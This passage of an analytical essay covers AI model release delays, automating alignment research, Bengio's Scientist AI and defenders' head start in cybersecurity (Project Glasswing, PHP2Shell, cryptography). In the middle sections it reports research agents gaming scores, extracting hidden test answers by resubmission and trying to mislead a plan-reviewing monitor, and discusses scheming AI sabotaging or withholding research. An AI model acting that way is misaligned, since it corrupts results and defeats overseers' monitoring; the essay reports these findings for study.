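| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. All the figures also depend on the same forecasting model, so the agreement between the two analyses is weaker support than it looks. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait gains so little because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

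In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reaches a similar verdict without a model. He optimistically supposes that, once AI starts to improve itself, it is still six generations of Claude away from the most dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days. He thinks this is hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop.

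These criticisms are right about time, but a delay can have other benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which a calculation of the training delay alone leaves out.

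Even so, a 60–90-day wait would recover less than half of the 12 months the government lost in the first example. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

### What is left of the non-agentic premise

A period without agents will no longer come about by default. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checks actions before its agents carry them out, and that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 alone.

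The assumption of weak fluid intelligence has also lost much of its support, mostly in 2026. Developers shouldn't count on an AI system being too inflexible to deceive them in an unfamiliar situation.

It still seems that no general agent exists. Such an agent would be competent in almost any domain, and a system that can't meet the standard of an ordinary employee at a research organization isn't. People therefore have some time to prepare, and can use capable agents to do so, but they might have one year or more than twenty. Nearly all of the forecasts leave enough time for repairs that take three months, but only the slower ones leave enough for an inspection regime that takes five years, unless governments also slow AI down by far more than a few weeks.

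## Whether such systems can advance alignment research

If general agents may be only a year or two away, alignment researchers can't rely on human labour alone. AI already does much of their routine work. According to *Alignment is not solved*, during 2025 Anthropic's model Claude took over nearly all the writing of research code and most of the reading of transcripts, which are records of an AI's behaviour that are searched for signs of trouble. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith imagines AI eventually handling the whole research process, from producing and criticizing ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. AI is closer to this on some tasks than on others.

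### The tasks involved

Running experiments mostly takes crystallized skill. To find out whether a model flatters its users, a researcher writes prompts, collects and scores the answers, and graphs the results. The training data contains many programs that do something similar. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* argues more generally that many alignment tasks are typical software and machine-learning engineering. Inventing a new kind of experiment, such as one to detect whether a model behaves well only when someone is watching, takes more fluid intelligence.

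Labelling a model's internals means working out what its parts respond to. A researcher might collect the passages that activate one component most strongly, notice that they all concern legal deadlines, and label the component accordingly. Language models are good at spotting such themes. A complete study also involves deciding which components matter and ruling out other explanations. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can do such research on their own.

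Proving new theorems can demand a lot of fluid intelligence, but AI's recent record in mathematics suggests that it can do this part of alignment research. But a proof only covers systems that meet its assumptions, and somebody has to decide whether a real neural network meets them.

Forming new concepts seems to need fluid intelligence most. Before anyone could test for scheming, someone had to think of the possibility and see how it differs from an ordinary error. Judging results takes both fluid intelligence and accumulated knowledge. Researchers can recognize familiar flaws from experience, but they have to think afresh about how much a test on today's model reveals about a more capable one.

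| Task | Ability it mostly needs | How people can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Crystallized, if the design is standard | Read the code and repeat the experiment |
| Labelling model internals | Crystallized | See whether the label predicts what will activate the component |
| Writing proofs | Fluid, if the theorem is new | Verify each step, often by computer |
| Forming new concepts | Fluid | Mostly by argument |
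| Judging results | Both | Mostly by argument, and experts may disagree |

A task can be hard for AI but easy for a person to check, as with proofs. Safety reports can be the reverse, since any modern language model can write a fluent one concluding that a new system is safe, but there may be no reliable way to find out whether it is right.

### Trials of automated research

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have tried to automate several parts of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with minimal human help, repairs safety failures by training the faulty model further. The agent reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training), and outperformed methods that don't adapt to their results.

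In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a more open-ended problem. People may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The experiment imitates this with a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The teacher labels the training data, with many mistakes, and the agents look for a way to make the student do as well as it would have done with correct labels.

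The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If the teacher gets 60 percent of test questions right and the student would get 80 percent after training on correct labels, a method that brings the student to 70 percent scores 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total. They did better when people gave each agent a different, loosely defined starting direction. Without this, most soon converged on a few similar ideas.

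The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could do well without using the teacher. In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some extracted the hidden test answers by changing one answer at a time, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ways to game the score.

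The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 probably overstates how well their methods work. Trials on other data are more informative. The best method, which the agents had developed on ratings of chat answers, also worked in mathematics and programming, but another carried over only to mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance.

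A larger trial followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. A separate program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

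For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could learn from each result and submitted about 150 methods per failure, whereas the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and that six human proposals closed 20 percent on average. But it also reports that the best agent method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

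The methods worked even on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They may also have made the models worse at following instructions, since scores for this fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. No single drop is statistically convincing, but ten out of ten is unlikely to be a coincidence.

A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that the team reported as its best came from a cheating attempt. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

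Most of this success looks like crystallized skill combined with great persistence. On flattery, 98 percent of the methods the agents proposed used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues took away the agents' survey of earlier research, the share of the gap the agents closed on flattery fell from 29 to 21 percent, although this was a single run. AI with weak fluid intelligence could probably do much of this work.

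The system doing this research might not have to be an agent. A person could ask a tool for a method, start the training run and paste the result back in. At ten minutes of attention each, 150 methods would take 25 hours of the person's time. In an ideal non-agentic period, this research would cost more than $4 an hour, but a small team could still afford it.

In the part of the trial closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable frontier model. After 60 hours it had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

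Another version of the paper has a more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), because the agents could improve only what people had already learned to measure. Within those limits, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But people still seem to matter a lot for creating the measures. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that build benchmarks and found that people were pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that agents weren't good enough at spotting where a research project's measure of success had been gamed, which limits how far people can leave this checking to AI.

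### Work that experiments can't check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls number-go-up research, they check whether a clear measure has improved, as in the trials with Claude. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment is sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. He counts mathematics as normal science because its methods of checking are so strong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

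A lot of alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He would use a huge amount of this automated work to find better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, AI could run thousands of experiments to learn when a model that is honest about easy questions is also honest about hard ones.

People can evaluate an AI's research itself or the process that produced it. Most patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, but they can find out where the surgeon trained and how earlier patients fared. Similarly, researchers could test an AI on problems whose answers they know, and study its internals, before trusting it on problems they can't check. Other AI systems could also help them find errors. Carlsmith doesn't know how much people could evaluate with such help. He doubts, for instance, that it would let typical online gig workers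 evaluate new work in string theory.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people estimate how likely it is that the next one is scheming. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong estimates even if no AI sabotages the work.

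Nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real chance to take over and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. That judgement is what Bowkis and colleagues call a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one with no clear criteria for success and which people make systematic mistakes in evaluating.

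Training can make an AI system's remaining mistakes harder to catch. Suppose its research tends to contain 100 kinds of error, and human reviewers notice 90. If developers train the system on the reviewers' approval, it may stop making those 90 and continue to make the other ten. Its papers would then look flawless to the reviewers. The system may also make errors that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

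Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming, and each of ten papers has enough evidence to halve the odds. The chance falls to about 0.1 percent if the papers are independent, but only to 33 percent if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption and together count as one paper. Papers by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and researchers may not know which ones.

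Most sciences recover from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the ether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct a mistake that leads a company to release a dangerous system.

Researchers could study this problem now by having non-experts use AI to judge work in a field where experts know the right answer, which would show whether a checking method helps. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them. Existing methods, such as having two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge, help break a large question into smaller ones. But some of the smaller questions still need difficult judgements, and these methods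 have no good way to combine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

Scheming would make it harder to use AI for alignment research. Besides sabotaging its research, a scheming AI could withhold its best ideas, and checking the finished work wouldn't reveal what was missing. Carlsmith hopes that AIs used for research won't scheme, or that people can detect and prevent it. He thinks it may also be possible to get good research out of a scheming AI, but finds the idea quite scary. In an ideal non-agentic period, AIs wouldn't scheme, but they could still make the honest errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

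### Whether people must make the breakthroughs

Some people, including the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the stronger conclusion that alignment needs conceptual breakthroughs that only people can be trusted to make. They argue that people who don't yet understand the problem can't tell a real solution from a convincing fake, so they can't hand the problem over to AI systems.

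If ordinary people aren't clever enough to make these breakthroughs, one answer is to enhance them. Whole brain emulation, for example, would run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Carlsmith explains that enhancement is attractive because an enhanced person might have human values by default, whereas developers have to work out how to give them to an AI.

Carlsmith replies that people can first build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, rather than building an aligned superintelligence directly. This should be no harder, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the AI researcher and then have much more help. This is a good argument against relying on ordinary human labour. But it doesn't address the view that unenhanced people would fail at both tasks, and Carlsmith accepts that human enhancement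 might then be the only alternative to never building superintelligence.

The main problem with human enhancement is how long it takes. A child born in 2028 from a selected or edited embryo would not be ready to do research until about 2050. Brain emulation could be faster with AI's help, but Carlsmith worries that it would still require a long halt in AI development. Even then, automated research could help by producing the evidence of danger that would persuade governments to wait.

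AI's recent successes in mathematics make it hard to believe that only people can have deep new ideas. But they don't show that people could recognize a deep new idea about alignment, where there may be no proof to check. For now, it is probably best to automate the experiments and leave people in charge of the concepts and the final judgements. *Aligning Autoresearch* favours a similar approach called co-improvement, in which people and agents do research together and developers train the agents to be better partners. It reports that such teams still get the best results.

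### A research system without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI researcher that has no goals, so that it won't scheme. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop this system, called the Scientist AI, and the predictor at its centre.

Unlike a language model's training data, the predictor's would first be processed by software that turns most ordinary text into a record of who claimed what. For example, "This drug is safe" would become "the manufacturer claimed in March that this drug is safe". Only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as facts. Whether the drug really is safe would be an unknown that helps explain people's claims, and the predictor would use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the drug is safe. The aim is for the predictor to learn to explain people's statements rather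 than imitate them, since imitation could also teach it human drives such as self-preservation.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls the second part of the design consequence invariance. Developers would train the predictor only to fit a fixed collection of data, and never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. If its forecast of a bank failure caused a panic that made the bank fail, training would not reward the predictor for that outcome. For hard questions, a component called the Explainer would propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor would estimate how likely each was to be true. A guardrail would withhold any answer that seemed too likely to cause harm.

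The paper's central result is an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Deliberately causing a major disaster would take many coordinated false predictions, and very few of the predictors that fit the data about equally well should make them. If one in a million of these predictors is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most 1 in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but does not measure them for a real system.

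A predictor like this could be valuable for the judgements that are hardest to automate. Researchers could ask it how likely a new model is to be scheming, and examine the statements its answer is based on. But the argument for its safety addresses hidden goals, not ordinary errors. If the data contained too little evidence about scheming, the predictor might be wrong, and people who used it to judge every study would make the same error each time.

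So far the Scientist AI is mainly a design with a mathematical argument. The paper lists requirements for the software that would rewrite the training data, but doesn't give a complete algorithm. Money is less of a problem, since LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems and block harmful actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the Scientist AI should also help researchers generate hypotheses, including in AI safety.

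The main objection is that a useful research system would become an agent. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the project's proponents haven't thought through what would happen if it succeeded, and that it would run into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. Research involves choosing experiments, spending money and changing plans, which either people or the software around the predictor would have to do. The safety argument doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the predictor, and LawZero is already studying such extensions.

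This is a serious objection to using the Scientist AI as a fully automated researcher. It is much weaker against a predictor that only gives people a second opinion on research, because people would still decide what to do with the answer. But the faster other AI systems do research, the less time people would have to make those decisions.

### The part that stays slow

The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose AI does 80 percent of safety work ten times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does 95 percent of capabilities work ten times as fast, a 100-day project takes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 days, which is about 6.9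 times as fast.

With these figures, capabilities researchers would complete ten normal years of work in about 17 months. Safety researchers would complete only about 5.2 years' worth in that time, even though AI would make them much more productive.

The shares are only illustrative, but there are reasons to expect a difference of this kind. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter points out that developers can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue or chip production, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable. Chen and colleagues note that some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Researchers could then test far fewer repairs than Chen and colleagues did in their trial, where each repair took about half an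 hour to train.

Carlsmith observes that evaluation is a problem for capabilities research too, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. Google DeepMind expects alignment and capabilities research to speed up about equally at first. If so, the gap between them might open only later, when AI does nearly all the easily checked work and most of what is left depends on human judgement.

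| Change to safety research | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| AI does 80 percent, ten times as fast | 3.6 times |
| AI does 80 percent, 100 times as fast | 4.8 times |
| AI does 80 percent instantly | 5 times |
| AI does 80 percent, ten times as fast, and people do the rest twice as fast | 5.6 times |
| AI does 95 percent, ten times as fast | 6.9 times |

Once AI is ten times as fast, doubling the speed of people's part of the work helps more than making the AI infinitely fast. A company could try to speed up people's part by training many more people to evaluate alignment research. Some judgements are hard to divide among several people, so doubling the staff might not quite double the speed. It also takes years to become a good judge of research, so companies would have to start training people before they needed them.

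### What would carry over to other designs

How useful all this work is also depends on how general agents are built, because a new design could make many methods obsolete. The specific repairs are the most vulnerable to such a change. Wen and colleagues found that their agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular data and models, and one of the best ideas achieved almost nothing on a production model. Chen and colleagues got their methods to work on larger models, but these were also language models. A method that changes how a language model represents a harmful request may have no equivalent in a system that works differently.

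Tests of behaviour should stay useful for longer. An audit that tempts an AI to lie can work on any system that answers questions, whatever its design, though a more capable system may recognize the audit. Proofs apply wherever their assumptions hold. The argument for the Scientist AI is about how developers train a predictor and doesn't require a particular kind of neural network. But it assumes that developers don't reward the system for its effects on the world, so it would give no assurance about the brain-like agents that Steven Byrnes expects, which learn from such rewards.

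The most durable gain may be the ability to repeat the research quickly. In August, agents took at most two days to find a repair for each failure they worked on. If a new kind of AI arrived and people could still measure its faults, a laboratory with working automation, tested safeguards against cheating and experienced reviewers could start again within days. The laboratory would need access to the new system while it was too weak to do much harm, and measures that captured the system's most dangerous faults.

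## Whether defences can be in place before attackers have the same tools

The coding skill that lets AI run alignment experiments also lets it find security holes, and criminals can use it just as defenders can. Whether defences are in place first depends on when defenders get access to a new capability, how fast they use it to find flaws, how fast people install the fixes, and when attackers get an equally capable model.

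### Calculating exposed time

A simple formula combines these factors:

exposed time = installation time − head start

The exposed time is the installation time minus the head start, or zero if the head start is longer. Both periods begin when defenders get the capability. The head start ends when attackers get it too. The installation time ends when the fix is running on the system, so it includes finding the flaw and writing the fix.

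Suppose a company that makes hospital software gets a new AI model nine weeks before attackers do. The company needs one week to find a serious flaw and two to write a fix, and a hospital takes another ten weeks to test the fix on its equipment and install it. The whole process takes 13 weeks, so the hospital is exposed for four weeks after attackers get the model. A model that found flaws instantly would only reduce that to three weeks. If the hospital took five weeks instead of ten, it would have the fix installed a week before attackers got the model.

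Most of the total exposure usually comes from the slowest users. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the software:

| Hospitals | Installation time | Exposed time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 weeks | None | 0 hospital-weeks |
| 300 | 13 weeks | 4 weeks | 1,200 hospital-weeks |
| 100 | 52 weeks | 43 weeks | 4,300 hospital-weeks |

Delaying the attackers' model by four weeks would cut the total from 5,500 hospital-weeks to 3,900. Helping the slowest 100 hospitals finish in 26 weeks would cut it to 2,900. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have the weakest defences. They want all of these to get AI-assisted security testing, and they want rewards for outsiders who report flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products.

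In an ideal non-agentic period, an attacker would still need a skilled person to turn an AI's advice into a working attack. Agents can now do much of that work. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can build an attack from public clues about a flaw. Software projects traditionally keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, but secrecy protects users less if a few clues are enough, so projects have to release fixes faster.

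### Project Glasswing

The biggest attempt so far to give defenders a head start began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for hacking at the time. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it first to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls a differential access programme. About 50 organizations took part initially, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more would join.

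The partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

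On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. This gave the original partners a nine-week head start and the organizations that joined in June about one week. Fable 5's safeguards blocked cybersecurity work useful to attackers as well as defenders, so the real head start was longer, unless attackers found a way around the safeguards. The head start would end when someone released an equally capable model without such safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan think models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

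Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a way to take advantage of it. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, so defenders using Mythos Preview had a lead of only about four months over attackers using GPT-5.5. By this measure, a fix that takes six months to install would come too late against those attackers, but in time against attackers whose model was only on trend.

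The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws made public at 21 large organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages at finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

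In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. He also complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that still needed fixing, but his complaint about fixes is harder to answer. The best public data on fixes cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain.

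| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to their maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Remaining reports | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from the mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, maintainers received about 149 reports and released about 23 fixes each week. At that rate, they would need almost four years to work through the remaining reports even if no more arrived.

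That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the reports are wrong and some real flaws are too unimportant to fix. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts even fewer fixes, only 217. But *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis, explains that this figure covers only flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include every fix that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. Neither number includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products.

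VulnCheck also reports that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws Anthropic is credited with finding, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders were fixing flaws before attackers could use them.

Companies that own their code can fix it much faster than volunteer maintainers can. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used a weaker model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to volunteers having to handle reports from outsiders. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a later Anthropic scanner, according to VulnCheck.

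Checking reports of flaws before sending them to maintainers helps. Cornelißen runs a small project that confirms each flaw and includes evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it has reported. Checking takes human time, though, which Anthropic also identifies as the limit on its own reporting.

More money is now going into fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. It also described a security product that lets customers benefit from Mythos 5 without direct access to it. The product runs the model in the background and shows the customer only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports that the software company Red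 Hat had fixed 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project by October.

Glasswing probably helped large companies make many fixes before attackers had the same tools. It helped volunteer projects much less. The dashboard doesn't count how many users have installed the fixes.

### The PHP emergency

In October, a leak left defenders with much less time than they had expected. After AI-assisted audits, security researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, they could let an outsider run code on a web server even if the website's own code was secure.

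The PHP team planned to disclose the two PHP2Shell flaws on October 22. The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026) reports that details leaked on October 20 and that the team released fixes the next day. Attackers may have known about the flaws even earlier, since Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to October 17.

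Defenders had a head start of minus four days, counting from the release of the fixes. By the same formula, a website that installed the fix immediately was exposed for 0 − (−4) = 4 days, and one that took two weeks was exposed for 18 days. Arghire points out that many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP. The fixes covered four recent versions, so the owner of a website on an older version might have had to upgrade the whole site first.

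TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes pre-emptive shutdowns by some owners, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access. A shutdown reduces exposure even without a fix, but a hospital or a power company can't easily take its systems offline.

Reports differ on how bad the attacks were. Arghire describes mass activity soon after the fixes came out, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found successful attacks but no large wave of them. Both can be true if many attackers looked for vulnerable servers but few got in. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The limited damage doesn't settle the question, because the shutdowns and quick updates may have prevented more damage.

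A small team of maintainers had known about a PHP bug for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), so defenders could have had much more time. Better AI for finding flaws would have helped less here than someone with the time and authority to fix a known one.

Automatic updates can get fixes installed faster. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that the developers of WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, released fixes for a flaw on July 17 and forced affected sites to update automatically. Wordfence, a security company, gave its paying customers firewall protection the same day but scheduled it for free users 30 days later. Automatic updates are especially valuable for people who can't pay for protection, although a faulty update could break many sites at once.

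### Replacing cryptography

A security update may take minutes to install, but replacing a cryptographic method can take a decade. Two discoveries in 2026 show how much it matters whether people are already using a method when someone finds a weakness in it.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers shouldn't be able to forge. Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, using the model at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Strength is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the work of breaking a key, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 would cut that work by a factor of about 18 quintillion. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review. But nobody had deployed it, so its designers could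 withdraw it the next day without leaving anyone exposed.

The second discovery, which Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December, affects cryptography already in use. According to their joint statement, each company found weaknesses separately. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer US quantum-resistant standards. *The Record* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

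Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. If two companies with excellent engineers and the world's best AI may need until June 2027, most hospitals and water companies will probably need much longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began looking for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Under the draft timetable it released that November, organizations would have had until 2035 to give up the old methods completely.

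The switch takes so long because organizations often don't know where they use the old methods. They have to search their own software, ask their suppliers, and make sure both ends of each connection support the new method. AI can help search and rewrite the code, but some card readers, cars and industrial controllers may need new hardware.

Secret data also needs protection before the attack exists, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca suggested adding the time data must stay secret to the time needed to switch encryption methods. If medical records must stay private for ten years and the switch takes five, the records are safe only if nobody can break the old method for 15 years. If someone can break it after eight, some records will be readable for up to seven years while they still need protection.

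Nobody outside a small group knows how long a head start defenders have on the December discovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third might too. Secrecy slows attackers, but it also keeps most defenders from learning which systems to replace first. For now, the best response is to move quickly to the newer standards and to design systems so that their owners can easily change methods again. HAWK's failure shows that AI might find weaknesses in newer methods too.

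### Software with fewer flaws to find

Defenders who fix flaws one at a time must keep finding new ones before attackers do, so some researchers want to eliminate whole types of flaw. Most of the flaws whose details Anthropic has published are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong part of memory. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. AI can help translate old programs into such languages, and Anthropic's open-source fund aims in part to support this kind of lasting protection.

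Developers can benefit from safer programming languages without rewriting all their old code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's security flaws to 24 percent in five years, mainly because it wrote new code in these languages. Older code tends to have fewer undiscovered flaws, since people have had longer to find them. AI that searches old code much more thoroughly could weaken this pattern and make rewriting more worthwhile.

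Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee. Programmers write down exactly what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code always does it. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, a proof for the more than 30 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 69,000 person-years.

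AI could change this because it is now very good at proofs. If it reduced the work of verification by a factor of 1,000, the Linux proof would take the equivalent of 69 person-years, which a large company could staff. A small, trusted program can check each step, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

People still have to state correctly what they want. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. Proofs also don't protect against stolen passwords or faulty hardware, and users still have to install the verified program. Starting with small, widely used components, such as the code that checks digital signatures, makes more sense than starting with whole operating systems.

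### Why biological defences take longer

Many biological defences need factories, trained staff and tests on people. DNA synthesis screening is an exception, because it mostly takes software and office work. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders voluntarily, has estimated that they have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. An attacker they refuse can look for a company that doesn't screen, so the share of attackers stopped could be lower than 80 percent. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's order on AI as a good example of what governments can do. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a revision of the US rules within 90 days, but the White House missed that deadline.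 Legally requiring every supplier to screen would close more of the gap than improving the software at companies that already do.

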